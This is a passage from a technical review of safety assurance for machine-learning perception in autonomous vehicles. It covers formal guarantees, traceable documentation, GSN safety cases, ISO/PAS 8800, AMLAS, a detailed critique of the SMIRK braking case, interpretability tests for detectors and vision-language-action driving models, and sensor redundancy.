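*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the methods for proving system-level safety and classifies the guarantees they provide. It calls error abstractions such as Hsieh's "perception contracts". The table follows the survey's classification and adds the main condition on each guarantee.

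| What stands in for camera and network | Type of guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates measured on a dataset | Probabilistic | The dataset represents real operation |
| Perception contract | Non-probabilistic | The network's errors stay within the contract |
| Weakest assumption | Non-probabilistic | Perception satisfies the assumption, or a monitor enforces it |
| Geometric model of the camera and scene | Non-probabilistic | The real camera and scene match the model |
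| Network that generates images | Non-probabilistic | It can generate every relevant image |
| Simulations drawn from a described range of scenarios | Statistical | The simulator and the mix of scenarios are realistic |

A non-probabilistic guarantee applies only when its condition holds. The survey classes Hsieh's method as non-probabilistic because the proof covers every estimate inside the circles. Păsăreanu and colleagues had described the same method as giving only a probabilistic result, because sampling is the only evidence that real estimates fall inside the circles. Both descriptions are accurate, but the probabilistic one matters more to someone deciding whether to approve a vehicle.

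Modelling the camera explicitly removes some of this dependence on samples but is hard to scale. One of the surveyed methods calculates exactly which images a camera could take in a computer-built scene. It took about an hour on its largest scenes, which had up to 800 triangle edges, far fewer than a realistic street would need. Mitra and colleagues also caution that guarantees based on recorded data hold only within a narrow ODD, and that it is still an open question how to carry a proof over to a retrained network.

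### Can a conditional proof support approval?

A sceptical assessor could say that a proof based on an unproved assumption certifies nothing. The controller was probably never the main worry, and the difficult question about perception remains open. Readers may also remember the proof and forget the assumption. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of assumptions in research on computer-controlled physical systems, found that researchers state their assumptions about perception less often when they guarantee safety than when they make claims about feasibility or performance. Accurate sensing also seems to be an unstated assumption in many analyses.

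The main reply is that the proof gives testers something definite to measure. An average accuracy score treats all errors alike, whereas the TaxiNet analysis identifies which wrong estimates are dangerous in each position. Testers who know the aircraft's true position can check the network for these errors one image at a time. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses the resulting conditions to help set requirements for the network. Hsieh's precision scores show where in the lane to collect more data. Mitra and colleagues describe how engineers can also use a contract to set the ODD, by narrowing the permitted conditions until the network meets the contract. One team used this approach to find the light levels and sun angles at which an automated aircraft landing was safe.

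The objection is right about a conditional proof on its own, but the reply justifies including one in a safety case. The assessor also needs evidence of how often the proof's assumption fails, and for how long. The overall percentage of acceptable frames can't show this, because consecutive frames tend to fail together.

The approach is harder to apply to pedestrian detection. If a detector misses a pedestrian, it gives no distance, so a limit on distance error does not apply. To rule out a collision, an assumption about the detector must also limit how late it may first report each person the car could hit.

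## Writing a system description an assessor can trace

An assessor may receive a proof about steering, a folder of simulator tests and a labelled set of images, all meant to support the same safety claim. To judge them, the assessor has to know which requirement each item supports and which version of the network it concerns. A traceable system description records those links. The table lists its main documents in the order engineers first write them, though they often revise earlier documents after later findings.

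| Document | What it records | What it must link to |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function and operating conditions | What the system does, and its ODD | The hazards that could arise in that use |
| Architecture | Sensors, components, connections and fallbacks | The hazards that each component's failure could cause |
| Safety requirements | Measurable limits on behaviour | The hazard each limit controls, and the component that must meet it |
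| Data requirements | What the images and labels must contain | The safety requirement each one supports |
| Dataset record | Sources, labelling, exclusions, and the split between training and testing | The data requirements, and the ODD conditions each part covers |
| Training record | Starting weights, settings, and reasons for choosing the final model | The exact dataset version, and the file of weights that resulted |
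| Test results | Pass criteria, counts and failures | The requirement, the test data and the tested version |
| Known limits | Conditions in which the system performs badly | The test that revealed each limit, and the restriction or safeguard that deals with it |
| Change history | What changed, when and why | Every document the change affects, and the tests to repeat |

The links between hazards, requirements and tests have to work in both directions, so that an assessor can start from a hazard and find requirements that nobody tested, or start from a test and check whether it relates to any hazard. Approval rules require additional documentation.

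### Claims, arguments and evidence

These documents supply the evidence, and the safety case explains why that evidence is sufficient. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the detector meets its safety requirements". An argument divides the claim into smaller ones until a document can support each one directly.

Many industries draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the main elements of GSN. The examples below come from the safety case for SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system.

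| GSN element | Role | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The pedestrian detector satisfies its safety requirements within the ODD |
| Context | The conditions in which the claim applies | The ODD and the system description |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes as true | Engineers defined those safety requirements correctly |
| Strategy | How the claim divides into smaller ones | Argue separately about development and deployment |
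| Justification | Why that step is reasonable | Testing suits so complex a network better than less mature formal methods |
| Solution | The evidence | The verification test results |

GSN also has a symbol for a claim that still lacks support, so a reader can see where a case is unfinished.

Assumptions deserve as much attention as evidence. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from a consortium of vehicle companies, consultancies and academics, places the vehicle's safety case within road transport as a whole, where the people in the vehicle and the organisations that maintain roads and signs also affect safety. Each organisation makes assumptions about the others, but MISRA found that no single body has the job of checking them. For example, a manufacturer may assume that road authorities keep lane markings visible, while the authorities assume that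 cars can cope with worn ones. The car could then leave its lane even if each had a sound case for its own part.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and a detector for stop signs

ISO/PAS 8800 sets out what the AI part of such a case should contain. Its nine main chapters cover safety management, assurance arguments, safety requirements, the choice of technology and architecture, data, verification and validation, safety analysis, operation, and confidence in development tools. Each chapter ends with a list of the documents the work should produce. ISO explains in the introduction that AI is too varied, and changes too quickly, for detailed rules that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Following the specification therefore does not establish safety by itself.

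*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example published by the British Standards Institution (BSI), applies the specification to a traffic-sign detector. Several of the mandatory requirements it lists concern traceability. Each refined safety requirement must trace to a higher requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure, and dataset requirements must trace to safety requirements. Every test needs a pass criterion. If the detector meets its requirements only in some conditions, its developers must tell the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle.

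The example begins with a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, and derives three requirements from it:

- The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 m.
- It must rarely report a stop sign where there is none.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

Hawkins then combines these into one target for the network, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit. The network must meet the target across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage.

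That step loses information. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs, draws every box perfectly and never raises a false alarm scores 0.90. It meets the target but misses twice as many signs as the first requirement allows. Hawkins notes that developers must justify the threshold against all three requirements, but explains only how to check it against the position limit.

Five data requirements follow, including that the images resemble those from the vehicle's own camera, show signs used in the UK, and cover every workable combination of the listed conditions. The dataset holds about 52,000 images from German roads, taken with a different camera. Hawkins argues that the two cameras perform comparably and have the same resolution, and describes removing signs that Britain does not use. But removing foreign signs does not add missing British ones, and signs will usually appear on the other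 side of the image when the car drives on the left.

The listed conditions allow 1,728 combinations, or about 74,000 if each of the dataset's 43 sign types must appear in each one. Some combinations cannot occur, but 52,000 images are unlikely to cover the rest. The developers added synthetic images where there were too few examples of heavy rain.

In the final tests, the chosen network kept a score of 0.9 only up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. The requirement covered fog up to "high", so this result belongs among the known limits. The vehicle's engineers could ask for a better detector or restrict the ODD to lighter fog. To restrict the ODD, someone would have to convert 0.5 into a visibility in metres that the car can measure.

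*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for each AI component. It argues that they have not done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves in some conditions and ask a person to take over when needed. The BSI example likewise omits the permitted number of missed signs and the calculation that leads from it to 95%. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that the methods in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are also incomplete for large language models in vehicles.

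### The York method

Researchers at the University of York developed a more detailed procedure, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Define the learned component's role and the safety requirements it inherits from the vehicle.
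2. Translate those into requirements that engineers can test on a network.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train candidate networks and choose one.
5. Verify the chosen network on data that played no part in its development.
6. Install it in the full system and test it there.

Each AMLAS stage has a GSN diagram template that developers fill in with their project's details as they work. If a test fails, they may have to return to any earlier stage. A complete application produces 34 lettered documents. Hawkins helped to create AMLAS and wrote the BSI example, so the close match between the two is not independent support for either.

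A requirement's meaning is most likely to change in the second stage. In one of the guidance's examples, the vehicle must identify pedestrians near a crossing and locate them correctly. For the network, this becomes a rule that every box it produces must be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that contains the whole person. A detector that never produced a box would satisfy that rule, so the network also needs a limit on how many people it misses.

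AMLAS starts from the safety requirements that the vehicle's engineers supply, and its argument explicitly assumes that these requirements are right. If they are wrong, a developer can complete all six stages correctly and still have an unsafe car. Hawkins and colleagues expect the safety case for the whole vehicle to justify the assumption. AMLAS mainly suits networks that finish learning from labelled examples before use. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds that AMLAS focuses more on development than on what happens once the system is in use.

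### SMIRK, from a hazard to a test figure

The SMIRK team applied AMLAS without its inventors' involvement and published everything, including the code, 185 GB of images and the complete safety case. Scripts generated the data by running eight simulated figures through 616 scenarios each. The scripts also ran 100 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders to check that the system would not brake for them.

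The team divided the figures between training and testing, so the final test used figures that were not in the training data: a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male road worker. Engineers who had not helped develop the network ran this test. The table traces one claim through the published documents.

| Step | Entry in the SMIRK documents |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The system misses a pedestrian, with a high risk of death |
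| Vehicle requirement | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Detector requirement | Identify pedestrians when the time to collision is under four seconds |
| Performance limit | Miss no more than 7% within 50 m |
| Data requirement | Include every type of pedestrian in the ODD |
| Test data | 92,592 images within 50 m |
| Result for the detector alone | 165 misses (0.18%) |
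| Result with the out-of-distribution check | 2,927 misses (3.2%) |

The out-of-distribution check is the monitor that rejects images unlike the training data. Two of the published results tables give different totals for misses with this check applied, 2,972 and 2,927. The correct total is 2,927, because the check discarded 2,762 correct detections in addition to the original 165 misses.

The overall result is within the limit, but the system misses the road worker too often. With the check, it missed him in 2,600 images instead of 54, while the woman's total rose only from 74 to 87. All the extra misses occurred within 50 m. Because each figure walked through the same scenarios, roughly 29,000 of the images within that range must show him, so his miss rate there is between 8% and 9%. That is above the 7% limit, and under a separate requirement, detection must not depend on a person's appearance.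 Perhaps his work clothes differed too much from the clothes in the training images.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* gives a detailed breakdown for children, whom it treats as the most difficult group, but not for the road worker, who is also absent from its log of known errors. The complete system passed all eight tests that included him, but a system that failed in 9% of encounters with him would still pass eight in a row about half the time.

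In a second chain, the pass mark does not match the requirement. The requirement is that 99% of five-image sequences contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may contain two or more, but the results table uses a pass mark of 3%. With the check active, 2.3% of sequences contained two or more misses, so the team recorded a pass for a system that fails the requirement as written. The detector alone, at 0.13%, would have met it.

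The check is meant to prevent ghost braking, which the team considered almost impossible for a driver to counteract. Without the check, the false detection rate within 80 m was 0.21%, above the limit of 0.1%. With it, the rate fell to 0.015%, and the system rejected every cube and pyramid. The team therefore accepted more missed pedestrians in return for less ghost braking, a trade-off that would be harder to justify in an automated driving system.

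Even the 0.21% makes the detector look better than it is, because the pedestrian images diluted the rate. Only about 1,000 of the 208,884 test images came from scenarios with shapes. Subtracting the false detections in the pedestrian scenarios leaves 456 in those 1,000 images, so the detector alone may have mistaken a cube or pyramid for a person almost half the time. A per-image limit is therefore of little use unless the requirement also specifies the mix of images.

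In the full simulation, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a person ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car hit them at 15.99 m/s after starting at 16 m/s. The test still counted as a pass because it required only that the car begin braking. An assessor should also ask why full braking had almost no effect, since in the other collision the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s over a shorter distance.

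### Where the trail ends

In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it. In SMIRK, an engineer can trace a hazard to the requirements, the images and the tests, but inside the detector the trace ends at a 14-megabyte file of weights. Nobody can identify the weights that recognise children, or show that a particular requirement shaped them. Methods for explaining a network's outputs may offer clues, but they do not connect a requirement to specific weights.

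When SMIRK misses the road worker, the team can therefore only form a theory about the data or the monitor, change something and test again. If the change involves retraining, the team has to repeat the tests the detector had already passed.

When developers reuse weights from another project, an assessor also needs the record of that project's training dataset. To save time and cost, the developers in the BSI example started from a network trained for an autonomous truck, so their detector learned partly from images that their own data requirements never covered.

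Gaps in traceability can also be deliberate. SMIRK's industrial partners worried about legal liability, so the team largely removed the record of which company had contributed what. A real manufacturer could not do this, because an assessor may need to question whoever made a decision.

### How an assessor finds the faults

The easiest way to spot circular evidence is to ask where each standard of comparison came from. The SMIRK team took the types of pedestrian in its ODD from the simulator's catalogue of figures, then required the data to include all of those types, so the data could hardly fail. This is reasonable for a system that will only drive in that simulator, but it would not support a claim about real roads. Accident records would be an independent source, and the team did compare its dataset with Swedish ones. Children make up 12.5% of the dataset and 12% of pedestrian deaths.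 But the 12.5% is for the whole dataset, and the part used for training contains no children.

An assessor can find gaps in coverage by counting the images for each ODD condition separately in the training and test data. The assessor also needs to know how each condition was defined. SMIRK's data had to include partly hidden pedestrians, but in its tests this meant only people cut off by the edge of the image, not people behind a parked car or a hedge. With the check active, the system missed the person in 22% of the 1,031 images that met this definition.

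When a team trains many networks, it can fail to notice that some results are for an older version. The developers in the BSI example trained many candidates, and the haze result is for one called Model 3b. A digital fingerprint of the weights file, calculated for the test report and again in the finished vehicle, would show whether the vehicle has the weights that were tested. The fingerprint should also cover the thresholds, image processing and monitors, because adding SMIRK's check multiplied the nearby misses by almost 18 without changing the detector's weights.

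An assessor can spot a claim that is broader than its tests by writing the two side by side. For example, the claim might be "works in fog" when the system was only "tested up to 0.5 haze", or "99% of sequences" when the pass mark was 97%. *Defeater Cards* (2026) lists this mismatch among the standard reasons for challenging a safety case.

### Do safety cases confirm what their authors already believe?

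A team writes a safety case to show that its system is safe, so it has a reason to look for favourable evidence and to read doubtful evidence generously. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for reforming such cases, calls confirmation bias a "natural concern". It regards competent outside reviewers as a good defence, but notes that they usually arrive when the case is almost complete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns advanced general-purpose AI rather than vehicles, describes writing a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning.

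Both works argue from general knowledge of human bias, not from experiments that compare safety cases with other kinds of assessment. SMIRK offers a small test of their argument. Its team concluded that the detector met every requirement, but the published figures contradict this for five-image sequences and cast doubt on it for the road worker. Both errors favour the system, and separate verification engineers did not prevent them. The errors do not prove bias, because somebody may have copied the wrong pass mark.

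The same case also contains plenty of unfavourable evidence. The team reported both collisions, the monitor's poor performance at close range and the lack of girls in the data. More importantly, the requirements and raw counts are public, so an outsider can find the two errors with simple arithmetic. A bare statement that the system had passed would have hidden them. The charge is therefore a good reason to check a safety case before trusting its conclusion, but not to do without the documents.

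The main remedy is to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates rebutting defeaters, which suggest that a claim is false, from undercutting ones, which suggest that the evidence does not support it. The rate at which SMIRK misses the road worker rebuts the claim that it detects people whatever their appearance. Every image came from a simulator, which undercuts any claim about real streets, even if the detector would work there.

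*Assurance 2.0* recommends recording this search as part of the case, much as engineers log hazards. It also proposes a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe. An engineer writing one for SMIRK would have looked for the group the system misses most often, and would probably have found the road worker. A draft of ISO/PAS 8800 includes a milder version of the idea, an example argument with marked points where the author must separately justify confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence.

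These remedies can fail in the same way as the original case. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that an unsystematic search for defeaters is open to confirmation bias and depends on each reviewer's expertise. A team could list a dozen weak objections, answer them all and appear thorough. *Defeater Cards* notes that people can also manipulate numerical confidence scores to look rigorous. It proposes a written card for each defeater that records the reasoning, assumptions and possible harm. A team that dismisses a defeater has to record its reasons on the card, so that a later reviewer can reopen the question if the system or its surroundings change.

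## Checking what the network responds to

The documents for SMIRK, the simulated braking system, show that it often missed a road worker but don't explain why. Researchers have tried to explain such failures by making networks "interpretable", a word that covers several kinds of evidence. A system may produce intermediate results that people can read, such as a list of objects and lanes. Engineers may measure which parts of an image, or which internal signals, a detection depends on. Some recent systems also output a sentence that gives a reason for a manoeuvre.

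An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes. People tend to judge an explanation by whether it would be a good reason for a human driver, so an unfaithful one can still convince them.

### Heat maps

A heat map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to an output. D-RISE, a method for object detectors, hides random parts of the image, runs the detector on each masked copy and records how strongly it still detects the person. Suppose there are $K$ masked copies. Let $d_k$ be the detection strength in copy $k$, and let $v_k(x)$ be the visibility of pixel $x$ in that copy, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible). The pixel's score is

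$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{d_1v_1(x)+d_2v_2(x)+\dots+d_Kv_K(x)}{pK},$$

where $p$ is the probability that a mask leaves a given patch visible. A pixel scores highly if the detection is strong in the copies that show it.

To test such a map, researchers delete pixels in order of score and plot how quickly the detection weakens. A small area under the curve suggests that the map's high-scoring pixels were the ones that mattered. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) applies this test to a standard pedestrian detector, using 300 people from each of two driving datasets, PIE and JAAD.

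The area depended heavily on the initial strength of the detection, with correlations of 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD. The curve for a detection of strength 0.2 starts at 0.2, so its area is small even if someone deletes the pixels in random order. A worthless map of a weakly detected pedestrian can therefore score better than a good map of a strongly detected one. When Florez-Zela compared only detections of similar strength, the PIE maps still scored worse than the JAAD maps across the middle of the range, so a good result on one set of roads may not carry over to another.

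Deleting pixels also produces images unlike any the network was trained on, which can weaken a detection for reasons unrelated to the map. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, the result depends on choices such as the size of the deleted patches and the values that replace them.

Looking at the maps cannot replace testing them. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which did not use driving data, reports that maps from a method called Eigen-CAM still had a correlation of 1.000 with the originals when the network could no longer classify anything. Such a map may outline a pedestrian neatly because the pedestrian stands out from the background, whatever the network has learned.

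Heat maps of this kind also need a detection to explain. Florez-Zela had to exclude everyone the detector failed to match with a box, which was 1,614 of 6,000 people in PIE and 1,253 of 6,000 in JAAD, even with the confidence threshold lowered to 0.001. An assessor would most want to know why the detector failed on those people.

### Body parts inside the detector

Another method is to look for human concepts in the network's internal values. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) attached small models called probes to one layer of existing pedestrian detectors. They trained each probe on labelled images to locate a body part, such as an arm, without changing the detector.

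They then checked the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. Suppose a probe finds an arm with strength $a$, and the detector finds a person at the same place with strength $b$. One version of the rule gives the score

$$\min(1,\;1-a+b).$$

If $a=0.9$ and $b=0.2$, the score is 0.3. A score this low suggests that the network detected an arm but lost the person before the final output, and a runtime monitor could raise an alarm. Schwalbe and colleagues report that a single rule exposed a substantial proportion of detection errors. An earlier study, *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021), found that three networks represented body parts in much the same way whatever the person's size in the image. This is encouraging for detecting distant pedestrians, who occupy few pixels.

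A successful probe shows that the layer contains information about arms, but the detector may not use it. To find out, an engineer has to change the arm in the image, or the internal values that encode it, and see whether the detection of the person changes. The rule also cannot catch every missed person, because the probe reads values from the same network. If those values contain no trace of a person, $a$ and $b$ are both near zero and the rule gives a perfect score of 1.

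### Modular and end-to-end systems

In a modular system, each stage passes a readable result to the next. An assessor can compare the object list with the real scene, then give the planner a correct list and check the path it produces. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash in detail because Uber's software recorded its labels and predicted paths. A purely end-to-end system would have produced no labels and might have left investigators only sensor data and a late braking command. They could still have rerun the model on altered recordings.

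However, *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke et al., 2021), a paper from the London company Wayve, argues that a readable list of fixed categories can discard information the driving decision needs. Its example is a pedestrian walking a bicycle, which Uber's system failed to interpret in Tempe. The crash supports both designs, because the fixed labels helped to cause it but also made it possible to see the cause.

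Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes a compromise in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). It trains the whole model together, as in an end-to-end system. The model's stages exchange learned numerical signals that people cannot read, but the model also produces readable descriptions of objects and road elements. A separate component in the car checks each planned trajectory.

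The readable objects may not explain the trajectory, because the planner also receives information through the learned signals. The objects can still make the car safer, since a checker can use them to reject a trajectory through a listed pedestrian, whatever led the planner to propose it. Waymo's article describes the design but does not report an experiment on how much the trajectories depend on the objects. An assessor could ask for one in which engineers delete an object from the list, leave the other signals unchanged and see whether the trajectory changes.

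### Reasons in words

Vision-language-action (VLA) models take in camera images, generate text about the scene and then output a trajectory. The text might state that the car is slowing because a pedestrian is entering a crossing. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested in four models whether the trajectory depends on this text. They edited the text, kept the images the same and measured how far the planned path moved. They then subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording, and compared the result with the movement caused by blanking the cameras.

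The meaning of the text made little difference to two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved their paths by about 16% of the yardstick on average, while changing its meaning moved them by about 3%. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to meaning, but the effect was still only 14% to 19% of the yardstick.

A weak response to edited text can make a car safer. If someone inserts a false statement that the road is clear, the car should still stop for a pedestrian in the image. But the text is not what makes it stop, so an assessor should not treat the text as the reason.

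Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the direction in the unedited text matched the side on which the path ended. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes, even though editing the text had shown that the text's meaning had little influence on the path. The two probably agree because the model derives both from the same images and route instructions. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its text in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would give. This may understate the agreement, because some of the model's text describes a small nudge within the lane. On a road that bends left, for example, a car can nudge right around a truck and still finish to the left of its original heading.

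In another experiment, the researchers erased the object that the text had named, along with its shadows and reflections. The new text no longer cited the object, so the text responded to the image, but the path did not always change with it. In one scene, the text from Alpamayo-1.5 first described nudging right around a stopped truck and, after the erasure, described nudging left because of another vehicle, while the path stayed almost the same.

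Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. Under their strict definition of the second kind, the image $o$ can affect the path $a$ only through the text. If someone replaces the stated manoeuvre $z$ with another one, $z'$, then

$$p(a\mid do(z=z'),\,o)=p(a\mid z').$$

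$do(z=z')$ means that someone has imposed the new manoeuvre. Replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" must therefore produce a right turn, whatever the image shows. A real car could hardly meet this condition in full, because "turn right" does not specify where the kerb is.

Foutter and colleagues therefore checked the weaker condition that each step agrees with the steps before it. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge about 20,000 German driving scenes, after confirming that it agreed with most human judges in 87% to 95% of cases. They also trained a model to reason more consistently, and the table shows its results.

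| Link checked | Share judged consistent |
|---|---|
| Image and scene description | 69% |
| Scene description and justification | 86% |
| Justification and stated manoeuvre | 97% |
| Stated manoeuvre and planned path | 83% |
| Justification and planned path | 71% |
| All five | 61% |

The stated reason and manoeuvre almost always agree, so a person who reads only the text will find it coherent. The links to the image and to the car's movement are much weaker. Before this training, all five links held in 28% of scenes. Part of the improvement may reflect Gemini's preferences, since Gemini also labelled the examples used to train the reward. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that even fully consistent text does not prove the path came from it.

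They also inserted hazards such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model's path responded appropriately in 32% of them, but the text and path responded together in only 7.6%. The paper presents this as 1.6 times the rate for Alpamayo-1.5, but that is only about five scenes compared with three. In one scene, another model generated text about slowing down while its planned speed increased. The hazards were computer-generated, so these rates are a poor guide to performance on real roads.

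*Commit2Drive* (2026) reviews this research and reports that audits often find a weak connection between a driving model's reasoning and its trajectory. Developers can reward agreement between the two during training or add a monitor that rejects mismatches. Guaranteed limits on behaviour still come mainly from rule-based components outside these models.

### Wayve's argument and the case for explicit rules

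Hawke and colleagues argue that learned driving can be made safe without a readable account of every decision. They give three reasons. The vehicle's safety depends on its whole architecture and on thorough testing, not only on the network. Simpler, interpretable safeguards can prevent specific failures, even though they could not drive the car. Developers can also gather evidence from a very large and constantly updated body of driving data, much as medicine relies on empirical results.

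The plan lacks a way to identify the causes of failures, which the paper lists as an open challenge. For example, a car that runs a red light because it didn't detect the light needs a different repair from one that linked the light to another lane. How to revalidate a retrained driver quickly was also an open question.

Norihiko Shirouzu of Reuters reported in July 2026 that Nissan, which plans to use Wayve's system in a people carrier in Japan, finds it "difficult to peer into". Vijay Badrinarayanan, a Wayve vice president and co-author of the 2021 paper, replied that pre-programmed safety logic becomes brittle in unforeseen situations. Waymo told Reuters that end-to-end models are not enough to guarantee safety at scale. Christian Senger, who runs Volkswagen's competing programme, predicted in Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future* that European regulators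 will not accept end-to-end AI. Regulators have not settled the matter, and Japan has made its own proposal on such systems.

In TechRadar's *Self-driving cars aren’t the challenge*, Ian Horrocks, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposes keeping machine learning for perception and adding a supervisory layer of explicit rules that checks manoeuvres against traffic law. Engineers could then trace each decision to the rules behind it, and change the rules for a new country without retraining the network. To show the need for this layer, Horrocks cites reports of an automated vehicle entering a taped-off crime scene in London.

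Both sides have a commercial interest. Wayve licenses its driving system to carmakers. Horrocks co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies, which Samsung now owns. Oxford Semantic Technologies' reasoning software is part of a product from the supplier Forvia Hella. According to Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI*, the companies promote it as a source of evidence for European type approval.

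Turning traffic law into software is difficult. Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues found the current rules too ambiguous and inconsistent for machines to interpret, in *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road* (2023). Rules can also conflict, as when a driver has to edge past a red light to let an ambulance through. In *Unlocking automated driving level 3 & 4 through explainable compliance* (2026), Felix Kortmann, Forvia Hella's technology chief for the product, promises that the product resolves such conflicts deterministically. If so, the same inputs will always give the same answer, but that answer may still be wrong.

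More fundamentally, a rule layer applies its rules to whatever the perception system outputs. If the detector misses a pedestrian on a crossing, the software can still produce a valid proof that the car had no duty to give way. Likewise, a rule against crossing crime-scene tape helps only if the car recognises the tape. Horrocks's approach is better for auditing decisions about objects the car has detected, but neither his rules nor Wayve's learned driver makes it easier to explain why the car missed an object. The two positions also overlap in practice, because Hawke and colleagues want interpretable safeguards around the network and Horrocks wants a network underneath the rules.

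### Changing the feature said to matter

The main misuse of all these methods is to treat a plausible explanation as proof of correct behaviour. Suppose a car slows at a crossing, and the heat map and text explanation both indicate that it slowed for a pedestrian. The network might instead have learned to slow for the painted stripes. An assessor can test which one it responds to by changing one feature at a time.

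| Scene | If the pedestrian matters | If the stripes matter |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a crossing | Slows | Slows |
| Crossing without the pedestrian | Keeps its speed | Slows |
| Pedestrian without the crossing | Slows | Keeps its speed |

The original scene cannot show the difference. The last row matters most for safety, because a network that relies on the stripes could hit someone who crosses elsewhere. Slowing at an empty crossing may simply be cautious.

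Editing an object out of a scene can give misleading results if traces of it remain. Manalu and colleagues discarded scenes in which a vehicle had been removed but the red glare of its tail lights remained. The assessor should also remove an irrelevant object of similar size, such as a litter bin, to see how much the editing alone affects the car. On a test track, staff can avoid the problem by running the same approach with and without a dummy, keeping everything else the same, including speed and route. The assessor should decide beforehand how much the car must change its speed or path to pass. Even 60 passes in 60 randomly chosen scenes would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 5%.

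Passing the test shows that the pedestrian affects the car's behaviour, but the car may still brake too late. If the test fails, the explanation is wrong, though the car may still drive well for reasons nobody has stated.

The same method could show whether the road worker's clothes cause SMIRK's monitor to reject detections. The team could put the simulated figure in ordinary clothes, rerun the same 616 scenarios and count the rejections. If the number barely falls, the work clothes were not the cause.

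## Combining different decision channels

An engineer who cannot explain why a detector misses some people can still give the car another way to detect them. The Volvo that hit the pedestrian in Tempe had a second decision channel, Volvo's own emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off. A second channel is useful only if it differs enough from the first to work when the first fails.

### Forms of diversity

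The clearest way to separate the channels is to give them different sensors. A camera records colour and texture, lidar measures distance with laser light, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, note that glare and darkness affect cameras and that fog scatters laser light. Radar works well in these conditions, but can report ghost objects when its signal reflects off other surfaces. The networks that interpret the data also have different weaknesses. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that distance affected camera-based pedestrian detectors more than lidar-based ones. The lidar-based detectors did worse on people who were standing, sitting or lying down than on people who were moving.

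Two networks can also share a sensor but differ in design or training data. This is cheaper, but mud on the lens affects both.

A conventional controller can run beside a learned or more complex one. Jackson and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a secondary one based on the control rules of the older 747. In the general design, called Simplex, engineers work out the states from which the simple controller can still keep the vehicle safe, and that controller takes over when the vehicle reaches the edge of this region. But the standard design duplicates only the controller, so if perception misses a pedestrian, neither controller gets the information it needs to brake.

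A runtime monitor for unfamiliar inputs does not look for pedestrians, but judges whether the car should trust the detector.

A system with several sensors may still have only one decision channel. Many systems use fusion, in which one network combines camera and lidar data. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) reports mean average precision of 67% to 72% for four fusion networks, compared with 65.5% for a lidar network and 55% for a camera network. Fusion improves accuracy, but an error in the shared network can make the system miss an obstacle that both sensors recorded. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) points out that engineers have to test such a network as a single system.

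### Either, both or a majority

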